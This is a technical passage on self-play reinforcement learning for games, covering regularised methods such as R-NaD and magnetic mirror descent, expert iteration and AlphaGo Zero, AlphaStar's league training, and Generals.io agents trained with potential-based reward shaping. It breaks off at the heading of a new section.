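Instead of changing the opponents, regularised methods change the objective so that self-play itself settles down. R-NaD, short for regularised Nash dynamics, does this by adjusting the rewards. It keeps a reference policy ρ, and when a player chooses move *a* in position *s*, that player's reward becomes

*r* − η log(π(*a*|*s*)/ρ(*a*|*s*)).

The opponent's reward rises by the amount the player loses, so the game stays zero-sum. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(π, ρ), which is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they become more different. The constant η sets how strong the penalty is.

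Physics Today's *AI researchers solve game theory behind Stratego* describes how R-NaD repeats three steps: it adds the penalty to the game, trains until the policy settles, and makes the resulting policy the new reference. The penalty stops the circling, and updating the reference each time gradually removes the penalty's bias.

If two moves differ in value by 0.1, the penalty has strength 0.2, and the reference plays both moves equally often, training settles on odds of e<sup>0.1/0.2</sup>, or about 1.65 to 1, so the better move has a probability of only 62%. Using that policy as the next reference, with the same penalty, raises the probability to 73%, and repeating the step raises it to 82%. In a real game, the values would also change as the opponent adapted.

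DeepMind used a neural version of R-NaD to train DeepNash to play Stratego, a board game in which each player arranges 40 pieces with their ranks hidden and tries to capture the other's flag. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) estimates that the game has 10<sup>535</sup> possible states. Google DeepMind (2022) considered tree search impractical for such a game, so DeepNash chose its moves without it. According to *Stratego Master*, it won 97.1% of 800 games against the strongest programs on Gravon, an online Stratego platform, and 84% against the platform's human experts. That put it third in the rankings in April 2022.

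Magnetic mirror descent puts the penalty and the limit on each update into one formula:

π<sub>*t*+1</sub> = argmax<sub>π</sub> { E<sub>*a*∼π</sub>[*q*(*a*)] − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, π<sub>*t*</sub>) }.

Here *q*(*a*) is the value of a move against the current opponent, and η is now the step size. The first term favours moves that win. The second pulls the policy towards the reference, or "magnet", ρ. The third keeps it close to its previous version. For a single decision, the solution is

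π<sub>*t*+1</sub>(*a*) ∝ [π<sub>*t*</sub>(*a*) ρ(*a*)<sup>αη</sup> e<sup>η*q*(*a*)</sup>]<sup>1/(1+αη)</sup>.

With a small η the policy changes slowly, and with a large α it stays near the magnet.

If the magnet gives every move equal probability, the second term acts much like an entropy bonus. PPO then also has all three parts, because it maximises the advantage, can include an entropy bonus, and clips large updates. Rudolph and colleagues therefore asked whether ordinary PPO would do as well.

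Some theory also supports simple methods. In *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024) gave the first proof that a policy-gradient method can approach the equilibrium of a regularised hidden-information game in self-play. "Best-iterate" means that at least one policy produced during training comes close to the equilibrium, but the last one may not, so a developer still has to work out which version to keep.

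### Measuring the methods against each other

Researchers had long assumed that games with hidden information needed methods built on game theory, and their papers usually included PPO as a weak baseline. Most of those papers measured exploitability only in tiny games such as Leduc hold'em, a simplified poker with 936 information states (distinct situations as one player sees them). For larger games they relied on matches between programs, whose results can be misleading when the programs beat each other in a cycle.

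Rudolph and colleagues wrote software that calculates exploitability exactly in games with 6 to 27 million information states. If π<sub>1</sub> and π<sub>2</sub> are a program's policies as first and second player, and *J* is the first player's expected reward, then

expl(π) = ½ [max<sub>π′<sub>1</sub></sub> *J*(π′<sub>1</sub>, π<sub>2</sub>) − min<sub>π′<sub>2</sub></sub> *J*(π<sub>1</sub>, π′<sub>2</sub>)].

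A policy's exploitability is the average score a perfect opponent gets against it when that opponent knows the policy and plays each side half the time. A score of 0 means no opponent can do better than break even, and 1 means the right opponent always wins.

One of the five games was Liar's Dice, in which players roll dice in secret and bid on how many of all the dice show a given face. The other four were versions of tic-tac-toe and 3×3 Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. A player who tries to take an occupied cell has to choose again in the "classical" versions and loses the turn in the "abrupt" versions.

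The experiment compared three general-purpose policy-gradient methods, PPO, PPG and magnetic mirror descent, with four specialised methods: NFSP, PSRO, R-NaD and ESCHER, which builds on counterfactual regret minimisation. It tested each method with 50 random settings per game and ran each setting three times for 10 million steps, which took 5,250 runs in total. It then ran the five best settings for each method and game ten more times, adding 1,750 runs. These new runs matter because the best score among 50 settings is partly due to luck.

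The three general methods performed best and were roughly equal. NFSP and R-NaD matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. ESCHER was not competitive in any game, and PSRO was not competitive in nearly all of them, although PSRO sometimes solved the classical version of Hex completely. In the four board games, PSRO's median exploitability was about 0.99 or 1, so the right opponent could beat the policy from a typical run almost every time. For magnetic mirror descent, Rudolph and colleagues report about 0.14 in classical hidden tic-tac-toe and about 0.20 in abrupt Hex. Direct matches between the trained policies gave a similar ranking.

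Tuning helps explain why earlier papers had found PPO so weak. Exploitability was lowest on average with entropy coefficients between 0.05 and 0.2. Seven widely used software libraries default to between 0 and 0.01 for PPO, which suits tasks without an opponent. Anyone who tested PPO with these defaults would probably have seen it fail and might have blamed the method. In MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists* (2026), co-author Samuel Sokota says the field had not done the engineering needed to evaluate these algorithms rigorously.

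The result is strong evidence against assuming that specialised methods are better, but weaker evidence against using populations of opponents. The versions of NFSP and PSRO in the experiment learned their best responses with deep Q-learning, which predicts the value of each move, whereas the winning methods adjusted a policy directly. Testing PSRO with PPO as its learner would have separated the effect of the opponents from that of the learning method. Newer variants of PSRO might also do better.

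The limit of 10 million steps may have disadvantaged PSRO too, because it has to divide them among many best responses. When Rudolph and colleagues trained each response for longer, PSRO's results got worse, probably because it completed fewer responses. Early tests suggested that all the methods would have kept improving beyond 10 million steps. The four board games are also very similar, and all five games are tiny compared with Stratego.

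### Superhuman Stratego on a small budget

Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) tested the simple approach in Stratego itself with a program called Ataraxos. In *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*, they reported that it played far above the human level at a cost of a few thousand dollars. An expanded team published the work in *Nature* in September 2026.

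Ataraxos learned from 163 million games against itself. Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026), quoting Ars Technica, reports that the team prevented circling by making large updates early in training and small ones later. Large updates save time while the policy is poor and almost any change in the right direction helps. Near an equilibrium, large updates cause the outward drift seen in rock-paper-scissors, so small updates matter most there.

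Ataraxos also uses search, which DeepNash lacked. A second network, the belief model, predicts the opponent's hidden pieces from how they have moved. Before each turn, Ataraxos samples several plausible arrangements, plays out its candidate moves in each, and picks a move based on the results.

| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Training hardware | 1,024 specialised Google chips for two to three months | 16 graphics processors for a week, plus 4 for four days for the belief model |
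| Estimated cost | $3 million to $4.5 million at 2025 prices | a few thousand dollars |
| Self-play games | about 5.5 billion | 163 million |
| Search during play | no | yes |
| Results against people | 84% against Gravon's experts | 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss against Pim Niemeijer |

The Ataraxos team estimated DeepNash's cost, and DeepNash's number of games is inferred from their statement that Ataraxos played about 34 times fewer. Part of the saving came from a simulator that runs millions of moves a second on graphics processors.

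Niemeijer has won four world championships. If the players had been equally strong, Ataraxos would have won at least 15 of the 16 decisive games in about one of every 3,900 matches. AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer* notes that the program's strategy stayed fixed throughout, so Niemeijer could look for a weakness and return to it in later games. The match therefore modestly tested exploitability as well as strength, although one expert playing 20 games may miss a weakness that a trained opponent would find. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 games against participants who challenged it at the 2025 world championship, according to InternetUA's *ШІ Ataraxos переміг багаторазового чемпіона світу зі Stratego* (2026).

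These results show that superhuman Stratego play doesn't require an industrial budget. They don't show how much of the improvement over DeepNash came from the self-play method, because Ataraxos also used search and a much faster simulator. Playing Ataraxos without search against DeepNash would give a better estimate.

Search designed for hidden information can be very powerful. Zhang and Sandholm (2026) used new search techniques in Obscuro, the first superhuman program for Fog of War chess, in which players see only part of the board. Evidence that simple policy gradients train good policies therefore doesn't justify leaving out game-theoretic methods when the program chooses its moves.

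### When a population is worth its cost

For a two-player zero-sum game, the sensible starting point is now to train with PPO against the agent's current version, tuning the entropy coefficient over a range that reaches at least 0.2 and making updates smaller as training goes on. Playing a fifth of the games against past versions, as OpenAI Five did, helps guard against cycling and adds fairly little overhead. If saved versions still beat each other in cycles, it makes sense to try a stronger entropy bonus or smaller updates before building a league.

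A larger population makes most sense when self-play never discovers an important strategy. An entropy bonus encourages varied moves, but a surprise attack may need fifty coordinated moves to succeed, and random variation is unlikely to produce all fifty. A separate policy trained only to beat the main one can practise that attack even while too weak to win ordinary games. The main policy can then learn to defend against the attack.

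In games with more than two players, or with partly shared interests, playing an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees a good result, because the outcome depends on which conventions the other players follow. Training with varied partners may be necessary in these games even if self-play is stable. The comparison by Rudolph and colleagues doesn't cover any games of this kind.

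## Choosing between policy gradient and tree search as the teacher

Self-play can also improve a policy through imitation. The program runs a tree search in each position it reaches, and the network learns to copy the moves the search selects. Because the search looks ahead, it usually plays better than the network guiding it, even as the network improves. The drawback is the amount of computation, since the search may evaluate a thousand or more positions to choose one move.

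### Expert iteration

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, named this method expert iteration. It repeats four steps:

1. The network plays games against itself, and the program collects positions from them.
2. A tree search guided by the network chooses a move in each position.
3. The network trains to predict the search's choices.
4. The improved network guides the next round of searches, which makes them stronger too.

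Without the fourth step, this is essentially DAgger with a search as the expert. The fourth step makes that expert better as the network improves.

Anthony, Tian and Barber tested both halves of the loop in Hex, the game of connecting opposite sides of a board, on a 9×9 grid. A network trained on 400,000 moves chosen by an ordinary Monte Carlo tree search won 87 of 162 games against that search, so it was about as strong as its teacher. When the network guided the search, the combination won 97% of its games against the ordinary search. Evaluating the network halved the search's speed, but the guidance more than made up for this, because doubling the number of simulations in the ordinary search gave it a win rate of only 56%.

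### A full target for every position

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in 2017, is the best-known program of this kind. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a single network that outputs both move probabilities *p* and a predicted result *v*. Training minimises

*l* = (*z* − *v*)<sup>2</sup> − Σ<sub>*a*</sub> π<sub>*a*</sub> log *p*<sub>*a*</sub> + *c*‖θ‖<sup>2</sup>.

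The first term trains the prediction *v* towards the game's result *z*. The last discourages large parameters, which helps against memorisation. The middle term is the imitation loss, except that the target π is a set of probabilities instead of one expert move. It comes from the number of times *N*(*s*, *a*) that the search tried each move:

π<sub>*a*</sub> ∝ *N*(*s*, *a*)<sup>1/τ</sup>,

where τ is a temperature. At τ = 1, a move that received a quarter of the visits has a target probability of 25%.

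In the earlier position, the policy plays A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, although B is best. If a search with 1,600 simulations visits A 400 times, B 1,000 times and C 200 times, the targets are 0.25, 0.625 and 0.125. With a step size of 1, the middle term changes each logit by π<sub>*a*</sub> − *p*<sub>*a*</sub>, which is −0.35 for A, +0.325 for B and +0.025 for C. These changes are about eight times the average REINFORCE update in the same position. More importantly, unlike a single REINFORCE update, they don't depend on who wins the game.

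A game of 200 moves therefore supplies 200 of these targets but only one result, shared among all the moves. The result still matters because it trains the value prediction that the search relies on. If that prediction is badly wrong about a type of position, the search will produce bad targets for those positions.

Anthony, Tian and Barber measured the benefit of training a network on the search's full set of probabilities. They trained one network to predict only the search's chosen move and another to match its visit counts, using the same 100,000 positions. The two predicted the chosen move about equally well, with error rates of 47.0% and 47.7%, but the second was 50 Elo points stronger. When a search divides its visits almost evenly between two moves, mistaking one for the other probably does little harm, and the network can learn this from the visit counts.

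### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

AlphaGo Zero started with random parameters and used no human games. In three days it played 4.9 million games against itself, with 1,600 simulations per move, which took about 0.4 seconds. For the first 30 moves of each game, it chose moves in proportion to how often the search had visited them, to keep the games varied. After that it always played the most visited move. Random noise added to the move probabilities at the start of each search gave every legal move some chance of being tried.

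After 36 hours of training, the program was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to 0, using 4 tensor processing units (TPUs) while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

The score depends heavily on the network's design. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained four designs on the same self-play games. Replacing AlphaGo Lee's type of layers with residual blocks, which add corrections to their input instead of replacing it, raised the rating by more than 600 Elo points. Merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more. AlphaGo Lee would have been far stronger with the new design, whatever data it learned from.

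DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days and 29 million games. The ratings below come from a tournament with five seconds per move.

| Program | Elo |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days, with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat Fan Hui | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days, network alone | 3,055 |

The network alone, with one evaluation per move, came within 90 Elo points of AlphaGo Fan, which searched on 176 graphics processors. But adding search still raised its rating by 2,130 points, so even after 40 days of training the network had learned only part of what the search could do.

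AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master used the same search and network design as Zero but started from human games. It also used hand-designed inputs and fast playouts, so the match doesn't isolate the effect of the human data.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) applied nearly the same procedure to chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). The resulting program, AlphaZero, overtook the champion chess program Stockfish after four hours of training and the champion shogi program Elmo after less than two. In 100-game matches, it beat Stockfish with 28 wins and 72 draws, and Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. AlphaZero generated its training games on 5,000 TPUs, so four hours of self-play would have taken a single TPU more than two years.

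### The same network trained on human games

To compare self-play with human data directly, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a second network on the KGS games. It had the same design as the three-day network and played with the same kind of search.

The human-trained network was stronger at first, as expected, since the self-taught network started from random moves. It also remained better at predicting human play, matching the professional's move in 54.3% of positions from a separate set of professional games, compared with 49.0% for the self-taught network. Yet the self-taught network was beating it within 24 hours and finished much stronger. Even a self-taught network trained for 40 days matched only 51.3% of the professionals' moves.

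The self-taught network was also better at judging positions, even though it was worse at guessing a professional's next move. Its error in predicting who won the professional games was 0.177, against 0.207 for the other network. Calling every game even would give an error of 0.25. These figures come from the paper's results table, but its main text gives the opposite ranking.

This is the clearest evidence that imitating people, rather than the network, was holding the policy back. It's less clear how much of the difference came from data quality. Amateurs played most of the KGS games, while the self-taught network had about 30 times as many games and the computing power to search at every move. A larger collection of professional games might have narrowed the gap.

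The comparison also leaves out policy gradients. It compares imitating people with imitating a search, and a policy gradient with the same resources could in principle do better than both. AlphaGo's policy-gradient stage played 1.28 million games with one network evaluation per move. If the games were about equally long, AlphaGo Zero's three-day run needed roughly 6,000 times as many evaluations, so we can't tell from the two programs' results which teacher is more efficient.

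### Expert iteration against REINFORCE

Anthony, Tian and Barber compared policy gradient and tree search on a small scale. They took their best Hex network, already trained to imitate a search, and tried to improve it with either the REINFORCE procedure from AlphaGo or expert iteration. Improving such a network is much the same problem as improving a supervised policy that has stalled. They ran each method five times, using the same network design and no value network.

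For a given number of network evaluations, expert iteration produced stronger policies than REINFORCE and improved steadily, with little variation between runs. Anthony, Tian and Barber attribute this stability to the search, which considers several replies to each move it recommends and so keeps the policy from overfitting to its current opponent. REINFORCE lacks this safeguard, so it can favor a move that has a strong reply if its opponent rarely plays that reply.

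Counting only network evaluations makes expert iteration look somewhat more efficient than it was, because its search also ran random playouts. Adding the network halved the search speed, which suggests that playouts and other overheads took about half of the search time. The comparison also used plain REINFORCE, without the clipping or entropy bonus that later made policy gradients more reliable.

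With a value network and a longer training run, expert iteration learned Hex from scratch. It won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former champion program, when both used 10,000 simulations per move.

### Where the move values come from

The two teachers are closer relatives than they look. Grill, Altché and colleagues proved in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020) that AlphaZero's visit counts approximate the solution of

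π̄ = argmax<sub>*y*</sub> { Σ<sub>*a*</sub> *q*(*a*) *y*(*a*) − λ KL(*p*, *y*) },

where *q*(*a*) is the search's estimate of a move's value, *p* is the network's policy, and λ shrinks towards zero in a long search. Magnetic mirror descent and other regularised policy-gradient methods solve problems of almost the same form, with a similar penalty for moving away from the old policy. The main difference is that AlphaZero gets its move values by looking ahead, whereas a policy gradient gets them from the results of sampled games.

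The approximation is poor when the search runs few simulations relative to the number of legal moves. If the ideal probabilities stay fixed during the search, the error in any move's probability is at most (*m* − 1)/(*m* + *N*), for *m* legal moves and *N* simulations. With 250 moves, as in Go, that is about 0.13 after 1,600 simulations but 0.83 after 50, which is too loose a bound to be useful. After 50 simulations, at least 200 of the moves are still unvisited. Grill and colleagues found that solving the formula exactly, instead of counting visits, worked better than AlphaZero's method, especially with few simulations.

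A network can also supply the move values itself. Ota, Osa and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, trained one to predict *Q*(*s*, *a*) for every legal move, then computed a target policy directly:

π′(*a*|*s*) ∝ exp[(*Q*(*s*, *a*) + β log π(*a*|*s*))/(α + β)].

This is the magnetic mirror descent update with a magnet that gives all moves equal probability. The policy learns to match π′, so every position again has a target probability for every move, but without any search. Ota and colleagues call the method KLENT. It reached an average win rate of 50% against fixed opponents across five board games after 75 million simulated moves. The next-best method, Gumbel AlphaZero, a version of AlphaZero designed for small searches, needed 300 million.

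They also trained each method for 800 million simulated moves and then let all the programs search during matches. The table gives the win rates against a fixed opponent.

| Game | Average legal moves | AlphaZero | Gumbel AlphaZero | KLENT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal Shogi | 7.5 | 31% | 67% | 63% |
| Othello | 8.0 | 51% | 47% | 55% |
| Gardner Chess | 9.5 | 64% | 70% | 81% |
| 9×9 Go | 42.3 | 7% | 37% | 89% |
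| Hex | 90.6 | 8% | 47% | 98% |

KLENT's lead is largest in the two games with the most legal moves, where a search can give each move the fewest simulations. In Animal Shogi and Othello, KLENT and its closest rival differ by no more than the margin of error. Ota and colleagues caution that they measured efficiency with limited compute, and that search may still do better with thousands of processors.

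Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, came to a similar conclusion using Connect Four and 7×7 Hex, where a solver can give the true value of every position. Training a value network by looking one move ahead gave more accurate values than their AlphaZero, with much less computation. Search still helped turn those values into strong moves during a game.

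Full-size Go is a harder test. By Liu and Wang's estimate, QZero, which also trained without search, is about 1,000 Elo points below AlphaGo Zero's network alone. But QZero used far less hardware and was still improving when they tested it, so the gap reflects resources as well as method.

### Searching with a policy gradient

A tree search is only useful if it returns to the same positions often enough to compare the moves there. This becomes difficult when there are thousands of legal moves, or when dice or shuffled cards send each simulation to a new position. A good policy helps with the first problem by ruling out most of the bad moves, but it doesn't reduce the number of random outcomes.

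*Policy Gradient Search* (Anthony, Nishihara et al., 2019) replaces the tree with a temporary copy of the policy. Before each move, the program simulates several hundred continuations from the current position. After each one, it adjusts the copy with REINFORCE, using the value network's estimate of the final position as the reward. What the copy learns from one continuation also applies to similar positions in others, so the search doesn't need to visit any position twice. To save time, the program adjusts only the last layers of the network.

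In Hex, with 800 simulations per move, policy gradient search was on average about 65 Elo points stronger than simulations with a fixed policy and about 20 points weaker than tree search. When Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues used it as the teacher in expert iteration, the resulting program beat MoHex 2.0 by 375 games to 273. Tree search was still the better teacher, and its small advantage per move grew over many rounds of training. But Hex suits tree search well, and the experiments didn't include games with chance or enormous numbers of moves, where policy gradient search is most appealing.

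### Which teacher to use

Tree search needs a simulator that can start from any position, try a move, and return to try another. AlphaGo Zero had exact rules for which moves were legal, what position each one led to, and who had won. Policy-gradient training needs only complete games and their results. A video game that can't save and restore its state quickly is a poor candidate for search, even if it runs fast enough to supply millions of complete games.

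Games with hidden information are a further obstacle for tree search. *MAPLE* (2026) covers ways to extend AlphaZero to such games. One is to sample several possible arrangements of the hidden cards or pieces, search each as though everything were visible, and average the resulting policies. However, each search assumes that the player will know the hidden facts later. If a prize lies behind one of two doors, every search opens the right door, so the program may estimate its chance of winning at 100% when it is really 50%. It also assigns no value to scouting or bluffing. A policy gradient avoids this problem because the policy chooses moves using only what the player can see.

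The choice also depends on whether the finished program will search during play. *PokaiTrainer* (2026) compares the two kinds of training in the official doubles format of competitive Pokémon. Without search during play, a policy trained by imitation and then 256,000 games of PPO self-play beat a network trained on only 1,000 games played with search, by 58 to 42. With search during play, the order reversed. Similarly, AlphaGo's self-play policy played better than its imitation policy without search but was worse at guiding search. A program trained with a policy gradient can still use search later, as Ataraxos showed in Stratego, but the policy that plays best without search may not be the best one for guiding it.

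For a perfect-information game with a fast simulator, a short test can help decide between the two methods. Anthony, Tian and Barber point out that expert iteration can improve a network only as far as the search outplays it. It therefore makes sense to first add a search to the stalled policy, with as many simulations per move as the training budget allows, and play a few hundred games against the policy alone. If the version with search wins nearly all of them, the network has a lot to learn from it. If it wins only slightly more than half, a policy gradient is probably a better use of the same computing power, because it can play hundreds of complete games with the computation needed for one searched game.

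## Starting from human games or from random play

Self-play needs a starting policy for a policy gradient or tree search to improve. AlphaGo started from a policy trained on human games. AlphaGo Zero started from random parameters and still surpassed a copy of its network trained on human games. But Go suits a random start because every game produces a winner, even when both sides play at random, and AlphaGo Zero also used search to find better moves. In games where random players almost never win, human records may help much more.

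### Benefits and costs of a supervised start

A supervised policy plays sensible moves from its first game of self-play. Suppose that winning takes 20 correct actions in a row, each chosen from four options. A random policy gets all 20 right about once in a trillion attempts, while a policy trained on human games that gets each one right 80% of the time succeeds about once in 87. A policy can't learn from the results if neither player ever wins, so this difference can decide whether training works.

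Human games also reduce the need for exploration, because they contain complete plans, such as a sacrifice together with its follow-up.

A policy that starts from human games inherits the players' habits. The expected change in a move's logit is proportional to the move's probability, so the policy is slow to learn moves that people never play. If a random policy gives each of 50 legal moves a probability of 2%, and a supervised policy gives one of them 0.01%, the expected update for that move is 200 times smaller under the supervised policy for the same advantage. The random policy may not benefit from trying the move more often, though, because it plays the rest of the game too badly for the move to help.

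Collecting and cleaning the records also takes work. Players abandon games or stop paying attention, game companies change the rules, and logs often leave out what the players could see.

### AlphaStar

StarCraft II is a video game in which each player gathers resources, builds an army and tries to destroy the opponent's buildings, while seeing only what their own units can see. A game lasts about ten minutes and involves thousands of actions. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe how DeepMind trained AlphaStar to play it, and report about 10<sup>26</sup> possible choices at each step.

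Exploration is hard when a new strategy helps only if it is played well. Suppose a policy has learned to fight with ground units. If it builds aircraft, it will use them badly and lose more often, so training makes aircraft less likely. Training would favor aircraft only if the policy happened to build them and use them well, over thousands of steps.

AlphaStar began by imitating human play. DeepMind trained a supervised policy on 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%, then continued training it on 16,000 winning games by much stronger players. The second step raised the policy's win rate against the game's built-in Elite bot from 87% to 96%. On Battle.net, the official online service, the supervised policy ranked above 84% of human players.

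DeepMind then improved AlphaStar's policy with a policy-gradient method and a value network, but kept using human data throughout. The training objective included a penalty on the policy's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the supervised policy. R-NaD uses a similar penalty but, unlike AlphaStar, replaces its reference policy during training.

Another part rewarded AlphaStar for following strategies from human games. For each training game, the program sampled a summary of one human player's game, which listed the first 20 buildings and units the player made and what the player had at any point in the game. AlphaStar sometimes earned extra reward for matching this summary. This reward encourages a policy that still uses aircraft badly to keep building them, which gives it practice at using them.

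Vinyals and colleagues trained simpler versions of AlphaStar, using one map and one of the game's three factions, to measure what each use of human data contributed.

| Training | Elo |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from random parameters | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning from the supervised policy | 1,020 |
| Same, with a penalty for leaving the supervised policy | 1,400 |
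| Same, with strategies sampled from human games as well | 1,540 |

On this scale, a bot that never acts scores 0, the built-in "very easy" bot scores 418 and the Elite bot scores 603. The scale differs from the usual Elo scale, so the gaps can't be compared with those for Go. Without human data, reinforcement learning produced a policy weaker than the very easy bot.

The supervised start was essential, but most of the improvement over imitation came from continuing to use human data afterwards. Reinforcement learning from the supervised policy gained only 84 points over imitation alone. Adding the penalty gained another 380, and adding the sampled strategies another 140. The penalty probably helped because, without it, the policy soon stopped using most of the strategies it had learned from people and had no easy way to find them again.

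The result for random parameters doesn't show that StarCraft is impossible to learn without human data, because each of these runs stopped after 10<sup>10</sup> steps. That is a little over two days of training at the speed Vinyals and colleagues report for the full system, compared with 44 days for the final agents. The choice of test opponents may also have favoured versions trained on human data, since all the opponents came from AlphaStar's training and some followed specific human strategies. But the opponents' style is unlikely to explain a rating below the very easy bot's.

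### AlphaStar's league

StarCraft strategies often beat each other in cycles, so DeepMind trained AlphaStar in a league of opponents. The league contained three main agents, one for each race, and nine other agents trained to find weaknesses. DeepMind regularly added frozen copies of all twelve, and the league grew to almost 900 players. According to DeepMind (2019), the league started only from supervised agents, so every player was derived from an agent trained on human games.

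A main agent played 35% of its games against current main agents. In another 50%, it played past members of the league, with the hardest opponents coming up most often. The chance of drawing opponent *B* was

*P*(*B*) = *f*(*x*<sub>*B*</sub>)/Σ<sub>*C*</sub> *f*(*x*<sub>*C*</sub>), with *f*(*x*) = (1 − *x*)<sup>*p*</sup>,

where *x*<sub>*B*</sub> is the agent's win rate against *B*, the sum covers all the candidates, and *p* controls how strongly the draw favours hard opponents. If *p* is 2 and the agent wins 95%, 70% and 30% of its games against three opponents, it meets them in about 0.4%, 15% and 84% of these games. Choosing evenly among them would spend a third of the games on an opponent that it almost always beats. The last 15% went to past exploiters and to old main agents that it could no longer beat, if there were any.

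Three main exploiters trained to beat the current main agents. If an exploiter was winning fewer than 20% of its games, it spent part of its time playing older and easier versions, chosen with the weighting *f*(*x*) = *x*(1 − *x*), which favours evenly matched opponents. Once it beat all three main agents more than 70% of the time, or reached its time limit, it added a copy to the league and reset to the supervised policy's parameters. Six league exploiters looked for strategies that no member of the league could counter, and each had a 25% chance of resetting to the supervised policy after adding a copy.

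These resets are another use of human data. An exploiter only has to find one surprise attack, and it can do this much faster if it can already run a base and move an army. If it were reset to random parameters, it would have to relearn the whole game each time.

In the small-scale experiments, main agents trained without exploiters, against a mixture of current and past opponents, reached a rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised that to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. Agents trained by plain self-play were nearly as strong as those trained against the mixture, at 1,519, but were much more likely to forget how to beat their past versions. Their win rate against their hardest past version averaged 46%, compared with 71% for the mixture.

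The final agents played at Grandmaster level with all three races and ranked above 99.8% of active players. The league's twelve agents had each trained for 44 days on 32 TPUs. Vinyals and colleagues point out that this kind of imitation works only where a large collection of human games exists.

Copying people also shaped how AlphaStar used its controls. Its interface allowed actions that people can't easily perform, such as selecting any set of units anywhere on the map. AlphaStar made little use of these actions, which Vinyals and colleagues attribute to its training on human games. That suited a program meant to compete fairly with people, but it could also keep the program from finding a better way to play.

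### A Generals.io agent that started from human games

Generals.io allows a closer comparison, because one research group built a strong agent from human games in 2025 and a stronger one without them in 2026. Both agents played the two-player version. Players expand across a grid, gain armies from the territory, bases and castles they hold, and see only the cells next to their own.

Straka and Schmid (2025), in *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, started with 347,000 recorded games. Many were unsuitable because players had quit or sat idle, or because the rules had since changed. Straka and Schmid removed games from older versions and games longer than 500 turns, which often involved odd behaviour. They also required at least one highly rated player. This left 16,320 games, just under 5% of the original collection. In their tests, this smaller set produced better policies than a larger one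 that included weaker games.

After three hours of imitation training on one graphics processor, the policy could beat mediocre human players, but its play was narrow and easy to exploit. Straka and Schmid then improved it with PPO. In the final version, each new agent trained against its three most recent predecessors and replaced the oldest once it won 45% of its games against them.

A 45% win rate was enough because the learner sampled its moves, while its predecessors always played their most probable move. When both sides played their most probable moves, the same agent won about 55% of games. Straka and Schmid had found that when opponents also sampled their moves, new agents learned to punish random mistakes instead of playing soundly.

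After self-play rewarded only by the game's result, the agent beat the imitation policy in 68.8% of 2,000 games. It also became overly aggressive, spending most of its time gathering an army and launching attacks that experienced players could fend off. Starting from human games didn't prevent this, much as AlphaStar gained little from its supervised start without the penalty. Straka and Schmid don't mention using such a penalty.

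### Potential-based shaping

To correct the aggression, Straka and Schmid added rewards for gaining an advantage during the game. Such rewards are risky if badly chosen. For example, if a player earned a point for every captured cell, it could keep collecting points by repeatedly losing and recapturing the same cell.

Potential-based shaping avoids this problem. It gives every position *s* a potential φ(*s*), which measures how promising the position looks, and rewards the change from one position to the next:

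*r*<sub>shaped</sub> = *r* + γφ(*s*′) − φ(*s*).

Here *r* is the ordinary reward, *s*′ is the next position and γ is the discount. If γ is 1, the potentials cancel when we add up the shaped rewards for a whole game, leaving only the last potential minus the first. If a finished game has a potential of zero, the total is the result of the game minus φ of the starting position. The player can't change the starting position, so the policy with the best expected shaped reward is also the one with the best expected result.

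Straka and Schmid's potential combined three comparisons:

φ = 0.3 φ<sub>land</sub> + 0.3 φ<sub>army</sub> + 0.4 φ<sub>castle</sub>, where φ<sub>*x*</sub> = log(*x*<sub>own</sub>/*x*<sub>enemy</sub>)/log(max ratio).

The maximum ratio is a constant that keeps each comparison between −1 and 1. Suppose it is 1.3 for land and each player holds 50 cells. A player who takes five neutral cells leads 55 to 50 and receives 0.3 × log 1.1/log 1.3, or about 0.11. If the player then loses those cells, the reward is −0.11. The opponent receives the negative of each reward, so the game remains zero-sum.

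The agent with shaped rewards beat the one without them in 71.9% of games. Shaping doesn't change which policy is best, so it must have helped by changing which policy the agent learned in the time available. A reward that arrives a few turns after a good expansion is much easier to learn from than a result that arrives hundreds of turns later.

The full results are less tidy. Each entry gives the win rate of the agent in that row.

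| Agent | Against imitation | Against self-play | Against self-play with shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 68.8% | – | 28.1% |
| Self-play with shaping | 73.6% | 71.9% | – |
| Same, with three predecessors as opponents | 73.6% | 78.4% | 70.2% |

If each agent's Elo advantage over the last had added up, the final agent would have won about 93% of its games against the imitation policy. It won 73.6%, no more than the version before it. Some of the later gains must have come from learning to beat a particular style of play, so judging progress only by games against the latest version would have been a mistake.

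The final agent reached the top 25 on the site's human leaderboard after 36 hours of training on one graphics processor. It won 54.8% of its games against Human.exe, the previous strongest bot, which used hand-written rules, but only about 10% against the top five players.

### A stronger agent without human games

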